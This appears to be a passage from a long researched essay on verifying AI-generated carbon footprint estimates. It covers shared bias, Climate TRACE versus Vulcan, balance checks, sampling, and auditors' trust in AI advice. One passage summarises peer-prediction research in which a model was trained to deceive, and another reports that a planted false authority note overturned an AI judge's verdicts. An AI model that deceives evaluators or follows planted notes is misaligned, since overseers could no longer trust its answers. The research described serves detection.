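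The requested format also affects the estimates. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for several probability estimates at once. Asking them to attach weights to these estimates raised three measures of error by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Applying the weights to estimates the models had already given changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so most of the increase came from asking for the weights.

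**Changing the model.** *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that models from seven providers gave to the same material. Only 34% of the variation came from differences in the material. Another 33% came from some providers scoring consistently higher or lower than others, and the rest came from how particular models scored particular items. If footprint estimates vary in a similar way, a company that changes provider could report a rise or fall in emissions that never happened.

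*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running a data analysis many times with models from at least two providers. This is sensible, but similar answers from two models are weaker evidence than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

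**Withholding inputs.** Removing an irrelevant number from the prompt should leave the estimate unchanged, but the estimate often changes because models are prone to anchoring, where a number in the prompt pulls the answer towards it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studied this effect in small models. Longer reasoning did not reduce it across the seven models in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026).

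A prompt that includes last year's footprint could pull this year's estimate towards it. The reviewer can run the request without last year's figure, then again with a false one. If the estimate moves towards the false figure, consistency between years is no evidence that the estimates are accurate.

### A stable answer can be wrong

Repeated runs reveal random variation but cannot reveal a bias that affects every run. If b is the bias, s is the typical random error of one run and N is the number of runs, the typical error of the average is:

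√(b² + s²/N)

Suppose the right figure for the steel parts is 3,200 tonnes, but a model's answers average 2,560 and typically vary from that average by 320. A single answer is typically off by about 716 tonnes. The average of 100 answers is still off by about 641 tonnes, although the uncertainty calculated from their spread is only 32.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured the size of this problem by having fifteen models answer 529 estimation questions about 350 times each. For the median model, about 91% of the variation in error came from errors shared by all its runs on a question. Averaging 30 runs cut the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the errors had been unbiased and independent.

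The spread of the answers was also a poor guide to their accuracy. For four of the models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread but changed the error of a ten-run average by about 1% at most. When copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread fell by 93% but the shared error barely changed. A vendor could therefore make its estimates look more certain without making them more accurate.

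The models were fairly small open models without search or extended reasoning, and the questions covered a very wide range of quantities, so the 91% may not apply to the best current models or to carbon footprints. But the formula applies to any system, and a company without known answers cannot measure the bias term.

Confidence scores don't solve this problem. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of estimating a model's confidence. Most gave steady scores when the researchers reworded the prompt, but often failed to give different scores to answers with different meanings. A score that hardly changes when the answer changes does little to help a reviewer choose between two footprints.

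Reports should therefore keep different kinds of variation separate. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for testing AI brand recommendations, distinguishes variation due to chance, wording, differences between models and changes over time. Repeating one prompt averages out only the variation due to chance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends averaging over runs and wordings, and otherwise reporting the effect of model choice alongside the estimate. If one model gives 4,900 tonnes and another gives 5,600, readers learn more from both figures than from their average of 5,250.

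### Sensitivity auditing

Andrea Saltelli and colleagues developed sensitivity auditing for mathematical models that influence public decisions. It extends sensitivity analysis to the reasons for building a model, the interests behind it and the way it frames the question. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), an early account of the method, takes its title from Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a villager. The method's first rule is to check whether someone is using mathematics in the same way.

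The rules also discourage spurious precision, such as reporting 4,873.26 tonnes. But an uncertainty range can also mislead. If the manufacturer assumed errors of 10% instead of 50%, its calculated combined error would fall from 1,690 tonnes to about 340. According to the 2012 paper, people with a stake in a decision will dispute both the evidence and how certain it is. An auditor should therefore ask who chose the ranges and why.

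Framing matters because a good model can be used to answer the wrong question. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) gives the last rule as focusing on the key question and exploring "the entire space of the assumptions". If the manufacturer wants to know whether its steelmaker has become cleaner, a range around a spend-based estimate won't help, because the estimate doesn't depend on that steelmaker's own emissions.

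Researchers have begun to apply sensitivity analysis to AI. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests language models by altering their internal activity as well as their inputs. Altering internal activity requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial systems usually lack.

Sensitivity auditing doesn't produce a number, and its results depend on who takes part. The 2012 paper recommends inviting people with relevant knowledge to examine the model, which may be too expensive for every corporate footprint. But a company could at least show its largest suppliers how it classified their products. A circuit board maker would immediately notice that it had been listed under software, the mistake that caused the 600-tonne error.

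## Can one estimate be used to check another?

A second estimate, made by other people from other data, can sometimes reveal an error that would remain however often the first calculation was rerun with different inputs. But if the two estimates disagree, the reviewer still has to work out which is wrong, and if they agree, both may contain the same mistake. In 2026 a dispute about vehicle emissions in American cities tested how much such a comparison can settle.

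### Two estimates of the same traffic

Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups, companies and charities, uses satellite images and AI to estimate greenhouse gas emissions around the world. *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and Dass, 2026) compares the coalition's estimates for road vehicles with those from Vulcan, an inventory of American carbon dioxide emissions produced by Kevin Gurney's laboratory at Northern Arizona University.

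Climate TRACE starts with individual stretches of road, using AI models to predict from satellite images how many vehicles travel each one on an average day. It multiplies that number by the length of the stretch to get the distance driven. It then divides the distance among vehicle types, using a national average mix, and applies a fuel economy to each type. Vulcan starts with each county's vehicle emissions for 2017, which the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency calculated from registrations, speeds and other local records. Vulcan adjusts these for later changes in fuel consumption and distributes them among the county's roads, mostly in proportion to traffic.

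The researchers compared two versions of the Climate TRACE data, published in 2024 and 2025. These are the totals for 2021, in million tonnes of carbon (each tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide):

| Climate TRACE data | Urban areas | Climate TRACE | Vulcan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 599 | 222.7 | 125.7 | +77% |
| Version 2 | 260 | 113.4 | 232.7 | −51% |
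| Version 2 without its scaling factor | 260 | 348.3 | 232.7 | +50% |

Vulcan's total changes between the rows because version 2 has fewer urban areas with wider boundaries.

The paper's own headline figures are averages across cities, +63% for version 1 and −70% for version 2. They need care, because the researchers divided each gap by the average of the two estimates:

relative difference = (C − V) / ((C + V) / 2)

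Here C is Climate TRACE's figure for a city and V is Vulcan's. If V is 100 and C is 48, the relative difference is −70%, although C is only 52% lower. Northern Arizona University's *Climate scientist finds large errors in Al Gore-founded Climate TRACE* describes the emissions as 70% lower on average, which overstates the gap. For version 1, the same formula makes the gap look smaller, because a relative difference of +63% means that Climate TRACE's figure was about 92% higher.

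### The factor of 0.3255

In version 2, Climate TRACE multiplied all its predicted traffic by 0.3255 to make its results consistent with national road emissions in EDGAR, a global emissions database. This changed its total for American cities from 50% above Vulcan's to 51% below it (last row of the table). Climate TRACE had used a third estimate to correct its own, but matching Vulcan in those cities would have required a multiplier about twice as large.

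Gurney and colleagues could trace the gap to this factor because they compared the steps of the calculation as well as the totals. Version 2 had 12% more driving than Vulcan before scaling and 64% less afterward. Emissions per mile were about a third higher than Vulcan's in both versions, partly because Climate TRACE assumed that cars travel 20.9 miles per gallon, while Vulcan's data imply 27.2. In version 1, driving was also about a third higher than Vulcan's, so total emissions were about 77% higher (1.33 × 1.33 ≈ 1.77). In version 2, the high emissions per mile partly offset the shortfall in driving, so the totals alone understated it.

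The AI therefore did better than the headlines suggested, since it predicted the traffic, while the fuel economies and the scaling factor were ordinary constants. An earlier comparison of power plants had a similar result. According to Northern Arizona University's *NAU scientist raises questions about Al Gore-founded global climate pollution database*, Climate TRACE's figures were 50% lower on average, but only about 4% of the plants used an AI-based method, and the large differences came from the other plants. However, Climate TRACE trained its traffic models on American roads and applies them everywhere, so a good match in Ohio is only weak evidence that its estimates for Lagos are accurate.

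The correlation with Vulcan across cities was 0.99 in all three rows of the table. Correlation measures whether two sets of figures rise and fall together, and multiplying every city's traffic by 0.3255 barely changes that pattern. Los Angeles has more traffic than Boise in any dataset. A correlation of 0.99 shows that a vendor's estimates put cities, or products, in roughly the right order, but the estimates could all be half the correct size.

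### Is Vulcan good enough to be the standard?

As with the hospital estimates described earlier, the gap between the two totals is enough to set a minimum for the larger error. At least one total must be off by a factor of at least the square root of their ratio, which for version 2 is √(232.7 / 113.4), or 1.43. The gap does not show which total has the larger error.

To show that the error was in Climate TRACE, Gurney and colleagues needed separate evidence that Vulcan was close to the truth. They put Vulcan's uncertainty at ±14.2%, with 95% confidence. For the version 2 cities, that means a total between 200 and 266 million tonnes, so Climate TRACE's 113 million would be at least 43% too low. Climate TRACE's estimates for 258 of the 260 individual cities also fell outside Vulcan's range. However, the ±14.2% applies to whole counties, and the researchers did not widen it when they divided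 each county's emissions among its roads, which must add some error.

The researchers also compared Vulcan with emissions they calculated from 810 permanent traffic counters, which record how many vehicles of each type pass every hour. Vulcan's figures for the same stretches of road differed by only 0.13% on average, with a typical spread of about 9% either way. This is the strongest evidence in Vulcan's favour, but converting vehicle counts into emissions depends on assumptions about fuel use. Data on small local roads are also scarce, though these roads produce only about a tenth of the emissions in the cities studied.

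*Advancing high-resolution U.S. onroad fossil fuel carbon dioxide emissions estimates* (Dass, Gurney and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, reports a less favorable result. Vulcan was 14.5% below emissions observed at a sample of monitoring sites, though the two tests may have used different sites or methods. The paper also compared Vulcan with DARTE, another inventory of American road emissions. Their national totals were within about 5% of each other, but in urban areas they differed by an average of 38%, partly because DARTE had counted as roads some paths that cars cannot use.

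Gurney and colleagues acknowledge that Vulcan is not ground truth. Gurney's laboratory also produces Vulcan, so it has an interest in Vulcan being seen as the better dataset. Even so, neither of these monitoring results can explain a gap as large as 51%.

### Climate TRACE's reply

According to Gizmodo's *This AI-Powered Carbon Emissions Database Has an Embarrassing Error, Study Claims*, Climate TRACE co-founder Gavin McCormick first defended the data by arguing that such a large error throughout the data would have put the total for American roads far from the official figure. The total was 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2021, against 1.45 billion in the official inventory.

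A dataset can have the right national total and still have the wrong city figures, because it can assign too few emissions to cities and too many to other places. McCormick added that Climate TRACE's total for American carbon dioxide emissions is within 1.4% of an estimate based on carbon isotopes in the atmosphere. Gurney and colleagues cite the same margin for Vulcan. Both datasets match the isotope estimate equally well, but their city figures differed by a factor of two, so this comparison cannot show which city figures are right.

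On 8 May, three days after the paper came out, Climate TRACE (2026) gave a different explanation. It said that a bug had entered its city dataset with release 4.1.0 in late March 2025, and that the researchers had used data from the two months before the bug was fixed. It also said that its current city figures differ from Vulcan's by 6–7% on average, and that its county and national figures are within 1.4%.

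If that is correct, the paper found a real error that the data's owners had already fixed. Gurney's team submitted the paper in October 2025, months after the fix, and does not appear to have answered the reply in public. But the reply does not identify the bug. Gurney's team describes the 0.3255 factor as part of the 2025 method, so the bug may have been the factor itself, a mistake in applying it or something else. A bug from March 2025 also cannot explain why version 1, published in 2024, was 77% above Vulcan.

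Climate TRACE also regrets that the researchers did not contact it about their results before publication, while the paper reports that Climate TRACE did not respond to several inquiries about its mix of vehicles.

Better version records would have prevented much of the argument. Climate TRACE warns users that it may revise past estimates as it gets new information, so "Climate TRACE's figure for Nashville in 2021" identifies a specific number only if the release is also given. The paper's methods section refers to versions 1 and 2 but gives no release numbers or download date, so those versions are hard to match to Climate TRACE's log of changes.

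The dates on the other side are also inconsistent. The reply puts the correction in May 2025, but the release note for that spring's data, from Climate TRACE (2025), puts it in release 4.3.1, dated 6 June. The two sources therefore disagree about whether city data downloaded on 1 June had been corrected.

The comparison showed that one published version of the city data was far above a well-tested inventory and another was far below it, and it showed roughly why. It did not establish how accurate the figures on Climate TRACE's website were when the paper appeared. A company that compares this year's AI estimate with another vendor's should save both datasets, because the result applies only to the versions compared.

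### Checks that need no second estimate

Some checks rely on physical limits or simple addition, so they don't need another dataset. The parts of a product cannot weigh more than the product, but many of the AI-generated footprints in *PCFBench* broke this rule.

Carbon atoms have to balance as well. The carbon in a furnace's fuel leaves as gas, stays in the product or ends up as waste. If a supplier burns 100 tonnes of coal that is 75% carbon, the most carbon dioxide it can release from that coal is:

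100 × 0.75 × 44/12 = 275 tonnes

A carbon dioxide molecule weighs 44/12 times as much as its carbon atom. An estimate of 400 tonnes for this furnace is wrong, whoever made it, unless the supplier used another source of carbon.

An energy balance works in a similar way. A factory with a 1-megawatt grid connection can draw at most 8,760 megawatt-hours in a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. If its grid emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, its purchased electricity can account for no more than about 3,500 tonnes. A model's estimate of 6,000 tonnes would require more electricity than the connection can deliver.

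These limits catch only large errors. A factory that runs one shift a day may use a quarter of what its connection allows, so an estimate could be nearly four times the true value and still pass. The limits also can't be used to check a supply-chain total that comes without a breakdown.

The other simple check is whether the parts add up to the whole. The factory described earlier emits 1,000 tonnes and makes brackets and precision fittings. If the bracket customers divide its emissions by weight and the fittings customers divide them by revenue, they report 900 and 500 tonnes respectively. The total is 1,400 tonnes, 400 more than the factory emitted. No single customer can see this, but the supplier can, and could prevent it by giving them all figures based on the same rule.

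The same check works on the road data. The percentages in the paper imply a total for all American roads of about 407 million tonnes of carbon, or 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The 260 urban areas in version 2 account for 57% of that total by Vulcan's figures, 86% by Climate TRACE's unscaled figures and 28% by its scaled figures. The 86% share would leave only 14% for every other road in the country. Neither Climate TRACE share is impossible, but both should have prompted questions.

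Climate TRACE may not have needed the national total to find the bug. It says the bug did not affect its other road data. If so, adding up its unaffected figures for the roads inside each city should have exposed the problem.

### Measuring a sample

A company that cannot afford to measure every supplier may be able to measure some of them. Suppose it buys from 1,000 suppliers, and an AI system's estimates for them add up to 100,000 tonnes. The company picks 100 suppliers at random and pays for meters and inspections. It has also fixed a rule for dividing shared emissions, so that each measurement has a definite meaning. It can then correct the total:

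corrected total = sum of all estimates + N × average of (measured − estimated)

N is the number of suppliers, here 1,000. If the measured emissions average 15 tonnes per supplier below the estimates, the corrected total is 85,000 tonnes. If the individual differences typically vary by 60 tonnes around that average, the typical error of the new total is 1,000 × 60 / √100, or 6,000 tonnes. The true total is then probably between about 73,000 and 97,000 tonnes.

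This procedure works however the AI system made its estimates. With a good system, the differences between estimates and measurements are more uniform, so the company needs fewer measurements for the same precision. Poor estimates raise the cost of measurement but do not bias the result. Unlike a comparison with another estimate, the procedure also shows the direction of the error.

Its weakness is the word "random". In practice, the company would probably ask for volunteers. Suppose that 30% of suppliers agree to measure, and that these are efficient firms whose emissions the system overestimates by 30 tonnes each. The system underestimates the others by 10 tonnes each. The true total is:

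100,000 − (300 × 30) + (700 × 10) = 98,000 tonnes

The original estimate was only 2% too high. But a company that measured only volunteers would subtract 30 tonnes for every supplier and report 70,000 tonnes, which is 29% too low. Measuring more volunteers would make the wrong answer look more precise. In general, the error per supplier is the share of suppliers that never measure, multiplied by the difference between the two groups' average corrections. Here that is 0.7 × 40, or 28 tonnes.

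The company can reduce this bias by selecting suppliers first and then persuading them to take part, for example by paying the full cost or making measurement a condition of the contract. It should also report how many refused. If 5 of the 100 selected suppliers refuse, their emissions would barely change the result unless they were enormous, but if 60 refuse, the remaining 40 are effectively volunteers again.

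Outside observation, such as by satellite, can check a country's emissions estimate without the country's permission. *An audit from orbit* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports satellite data suggesting that some countries miscount their methane emissions. But satellites detect gas in the air, not the purchases that caused it, so they are more useful for checking the emissions of a country or a large plant than for checking a buyer's share of a steelworks' emissions.

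### When one AI model doubts another

AI researchers face the same problem when they want to know whether a language model's answer is right and have no answer key. One approach is to ask a second model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. The second model did not write anything. The researchers recorded how likely it considered each token of the answer and combined the results into a score:

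score = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p)

Here p is the probability the second model gave to a token, and T is the number of tokens. If the second model gave each token a 50% chance, the score is 2. If it gave each a 1% chance, the score is 100, a sign that the first model may be wrong.

The researchers compared pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and measured how often the wrong one scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the second model's surprise reached 73%, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. On school maths problems, the figures were 62% and 58%. A simpler method, which takes more computation, is to have the second model solve the problem itself and check whether the two answers match. This reached about 90% on the maths problems.

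The method failed when both models lacked the same knowledge. For one pair answering trivia questions, the rate fell to 42%, worse than guessing, while using the first model's own uncertainty gave 85%. On the multiple-choice questions, a checker of similar size from a different developer could work as well as a much larger one, which suggests different training mattered more there than greater ability.

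All seven models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and every question had one correct answer. Some answers were numbers, but none was an estimate of an uncertain quantity. The score would also work poorly for footprints. A model that gives 98 kg a high probability might give the digits of 102 kg a very low one, although a reviewer would treat the two figures as the same. Comparing the numbers directly makes more sense for estimates.

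*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows what a reviewer can prove from disagreement alone. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of researchers each judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. GPT-4 preferred the second answer 18 times and the researchers did so 10 times. Whatever the answers were about, the two must have disagreed on at least eight pairs, and if each pair has one correct verdict, at least one of them was wrong on each pair where they disagreed.

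A reviewer can use disagreement between estimates only as a warning of error, because complete agreement does not prove that they are correct. Corrada-Emmanuel developed this method for choices between fixed categories and mentions numerical estimates only as a possible extension. In carbon accounting, it would be better suited to checking how ledger lines are sorted into sectors than to checking the resulting emissions figures in tonnes.

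### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction tries to get honest answers from people or models when nobody can check them. It rewards an answer for helping someone else predict what other participants will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely participant B's answer is, first without any help and then after reading participant A's answer. A's reward is:

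log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

Suppose the expert first gives B's answer a 10% chance and raises this to 40% after reading A's. A earns log 4, or about 1.4. If A's answer instead misleads the expert into lowering the chance from 10% to 5%, A loses about 0.7. The expert can be much weaker than the participants because it never has to judge who is right.

Under certain assumptions, no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. The basic version of the proof requires all participants and experts to start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second version drops that requirement but needs a large and varied pool of participants and experts. Neither version covers participants who coordinate their lies.

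The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 fields. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, which reduced its accuracy. Further training with peer prediction restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. By contrast, small models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

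Other results are less encouraging. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the method rewarded deception once two of the four were deceptive. Scores also correlated weakly with whether individual answers were correct. The highest correlation was 0.19, and with the 7-billion-parameter expert it fell to −0.16. The researchers note that even good scores produce low correlations when each answer is simply right or wrong. When they averaged the scores by field, the correlation with accuracy rose to 0.50, but it ranged from about 0.8 in mathematics to −0.56 in general knowledge.

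In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) asked models whether two texts describe the same source, rather than which text is better. When the researchers manipulated the texts to fool the evaluator, models asked this question still picked out faithful texts 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for models asked to judge quality and 50% for guessing. The researchers warn that the approach can fail if participants add useless shared material. For example, two footprint reports could match well because both contain the same paragraph about the GHG Protocol.

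Neither study involved numerical estimates of unknown quantities. A more basic problem is that peer prediction rewards participants for reporting what they believe, even if it is wrong. Suppose most models learned an outdated factor of 2.0 kg per kilogram of steel, and the right figure is now 2.6. A model that answers 2.0 helps the expert predict the others' answers and earns a good score. The one model that learned the new figure may earn a lower score.

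### Agreement from a shared source

Suppose two AI systems each assign 1,000 ledger lines to sectors, and each gets 200 wrong. The company has people read only the lines on which the systems disagree. The number of mistakes they find depends on whether the systems err independently:

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 10 | 100 |
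| Disagreements for people to read | 350 | 180 |
| First system's errors among them | 190 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

The first column assumes that each system picks at random among four wrong sectors when it errs. In the second, the other system repeats half of the first one's mistakes. The company whose systems share errors sees more agreement and has less to read, so its process looks better. But it misses half the mistakes instead of a twentieth. Adding a third system that tends to make the same mistakes would help very little.

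Climate TRACE and Vulcan are less independent than their methods suggest. Climate TRACE trained its models on American traffic data from the same source that Vulcan uses to distribute emissions, and both rely on OpenStreetMap for roads. A mistake in either source could affect both estimates. This weakens the evidence from their present agreement to within 6–7%, but not the evidence from their disagreement, which arose despite the shared data. Climate TRACE also says it compares its data with other inventories to improve its methods. If it adjusted its city figures until they resembled Vulcan's, the small gap shows that the adjustment worked, and the traffic counters would be a better test.

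A reviewer can look for shared sources in the provenance records of the two estimates. These records will be incomplete when an AI system's training data are secret, but the reviewer can also compare both systems' estimates with measurements from a sample of suppliers. If both systems overestimate the same suppliers and underestimate the same others, their errors are related, and their agreement about unmeasured suppliers should be given less weight. The company can also change the steel factor in a copy of the database and run both systems again. If both totals change, the two estimates count as one piece of evidence about steel.

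## Do human reviewers notice wrong estimates?

Most of the checks described so far end with a person reading an invoice, questioning a factor or comparing two totals. In experiments, people in this position often miss errors. They tend to shift their own answers towards an AI system's, whether it is right or wrong. Auditors also sometimes discount sound evidence when they believe a machine produced it.

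### Auditors who start from management's number

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous interviewed 24 very experienced auditors for *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (2015) to learn why problems with audits of estimates persist. They found that auditors tended to verify management's number instead of judging independently whether it was reasonable. A later working paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the 2015 paper's finding that auditors are more comfortable checking an estimate's components one by one, which makes them "more likely to overlook or justify conflicting evidence".

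An auditor who worked this way on the manufacturer's estimate of 4,900 tonnes could confirm every component without asking whether an American factor suits Chinese steel. Interviews can't show how often auditors make this kind of mistake. But the working paper also cites criticism from the PCAOB, which inspects audits of American public companies, that auditors rely too little on their own firms' valuation specialists. Those specialists often contradict management's estimates.

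### The same evidence from a person or a machine

The working paper tested what happens when an AI system replaces the specialist. Its 170 participants were audit seniors with an average of four years' experience at the four largest accounting firms. They reviewed a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses. Their own firm's evidence implied that the bank had overstated its earnings by 28 million dollars. Some participants learned that human specialists had produced this evidence, and others learned that the firm's AI system had produced it. The reports were otherwise identical.

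The researchers also varied how the bank had made its own estimate. These are the average adjustments that the auditors proposed, in millions of dollars:

| Bank's method | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform market data | 19.8 | 11.2 |
| Judgement of loan staff | 22.1 | 19.9 |

When the bank used market data, the auditors who received AI evidence proposed adjustments 43% smaller than the other auditors did. The bank had chosen only the two most aggressive of three price indices, although the data looked objective. When the bank relied on its staff's judgement, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

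The finding that the bank's method matters is less certain than it looks in the table. The interaction was significant only when the researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered details of the case. The published version, *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), reports the same pattern.

A spend-based estimate also looks objective, since it multiplies ledger amounts by published factors. An auditor might therefore defend it too readily against contrary evidence from an AI system. The experiment did not test cases where the company's own estimate came from AI, but there the same distrust of AI could make the auditor more critical of the estimate.

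The way a system is described can also affect how much reviewers trust it. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, asked 100 auditors to review the value of a patent. All of them received the same estimate from their firm's software, which contradicted the value under review. Half read that the software learned from new data, and half that its rules were fixed. When the future was highly uncertain, auditors who read that the software learned proposed adjustments averaging 6.6 million dollars, compared with 5.0 million for the others, a difference of borderline significance. When uncertainty was low, the groups did not differ significantly. Neither group saw a track record for the software, so any extra trust came from the description.

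Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, attribute some of auditors' distrust of AI to worries about their own skills. Experienced auditors gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI if they had just written about their weakest skills, but not if they had written about their strongest. In a second experiment, writing about their strengths led auditors to give AI-based advice more weight than a neutral group did. The extra weight helped because the advice was sound, but the same exercise might do harm if the advice were wrong.

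### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied reviewers who mostly lacked expertise in the subject. The title refers to the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The reviewers knew that a language model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions, which had two possible answers each and covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

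In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, asked GPT-3.5 about them and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. They moved towards that answer even when it was wrong, though only about half as far as when it was right. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but in an unplanned analysis they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

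The second study gave reviewers much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They stated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its answer. For a question about translating "I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the verb in each version.

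The guidance did not help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. It made them slower to accept GPT-4's correct answers but no better at rejecting its wrong ones. In the first of two recruitment waves, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers changed the instructions and paid $15 for each correct answer. Experts judged only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better guidance might have worked.

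Online research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that people who found support for any of the model's claims may have trusted its conclusion more. Alternatively, the wrong answers to these questions may have looked plausible online. Ten people who worked without AI help reached 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. That group was small and not randomly assigned, but its results give little reason to think that reading GPT-4's answers helped.

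Research could mislead a footprint reviewer in the same way. Suppose a reviewer doubts an estimate of 100 kg, looks up similar products and finds figures of 90 and 110 kg. They will probably feel reassured, even if all three figures leave out the same process.

### Newer models

Both of those models date from 2023. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a similar question, with a different design, using GPT-5-mini and more than 420 laypeople. On 122 questions where the model was least confident, participants saw its two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own.

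The model had answered most of the 122 questions wrongly, but about two thirds of the gain came from the questions it had answered correctly. Participants' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on those questions and by 5 points on the others, though the 5-point rise could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. But participants did not do worse when the model was wrong, so the result could also mean that the two answers gave them little help in spotting its mistakes. Stronger models now exist, and their errors may be rarer and harder to see.

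Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested what a reviewer should see. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had people check facts in text written by the company's Gemini models, with help from an AI fact-checker. These are the reviewers' accuracy rates on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was unsure:

| Shown to reviewers | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
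|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 62% |

Seeing the verdict and reasoning helped reviewers most when the fact-checker was right, but made them less accurate when it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence also helped when the fact-checker was right, and did not reduce accuracy when it was wrong. But when the researchers repeated the test with more practised reviewers, evidence alone no longer improved accuracy, and the full display with a confidence score reduced it.

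Replacing the human reviewer with an AI does not remove the problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that a single false note attributed to an authority could overturn up to 40% of an AI judge's correct verdicts.

### Too much trust and too little

When the answer is a number, researchers often measure trust by the weight a person gives to advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

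Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a reviewer first estimates 5,700 tonnes, sees an AI estimate of 4,900 and settles on 5,300, the weight is 0.5. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight is:

w* = r² / (r² + a²)

In this formula, r is the reviewer's typical error and a is the AI system's. The best weight is 0.5 if the reviewer and the system are equally accurate, 0.2 if the system's errors are twice as large as the reviewer's, and 0.8 if they are half as large. The reviewer who settled on 5,300 tonnes could therefore have trusted the system too much or too little.

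In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts and then saw advice. They gave average weights of 0.38 and 0.41 to two AI sources and 0.44 to a human expert. A weight of 0.4 is ideal if the adviser's typical error is about 1.2 times the person's own. Forecasters eventually learn how large these errors were, but reviewers of supply-chain emissions usually don't.

Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, asks whether following AI advice counts as anchoring. In the classic anchoring experiment, people estimated what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations after seeing a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%, although the wheel gave no information about the answer. An AI estimate may give some, so moving towards it can be sensible.

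People do not seem to tell good advice from bad very well. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants made numerical estimates in pathology, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They gave the AI's estimate about half the weight in their revised answers, and moved toward it whether doing so would make them more or less accurate. Under time pressure, they moved further toward it.

Reviewers are likely to trust an estimate too much when they are in a hurry or see a verdict together with its reasoning. Familiarity may also increase trust. According to the Wisconsin School of Business, managers at companies that use AI accepted more of an auditor's adjustment when it came from an AI system than when it came from a person. Reviewers are more likely to distrust the machine when it contradicts a method that looks objective or makes them feel that their skills are out of date. Commerford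 and Holman (2022) argue in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* that auditors judge evidence by whether a human produced it mainly when they are not thinking deeply.

Sometimes a reviewer should admit that they cannot judge an uncheckable figure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people admitted not knowing less often when they had AI advice, and that higher stakes did not significantly change the effect. A review form with only "approve" and "reject" would make the problem worse.

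### Making an estimate first

A reviewer who writes down an estimate before seeing the AI system's figure can compare the two. But participants in both studies by Recchia and colleagues stated a view first and still moved towards wrong answers, perhaps because their first answers were little better than guesses. The pathology participants also began with their own estimates. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance, so making an estimate first may help but not be enough.

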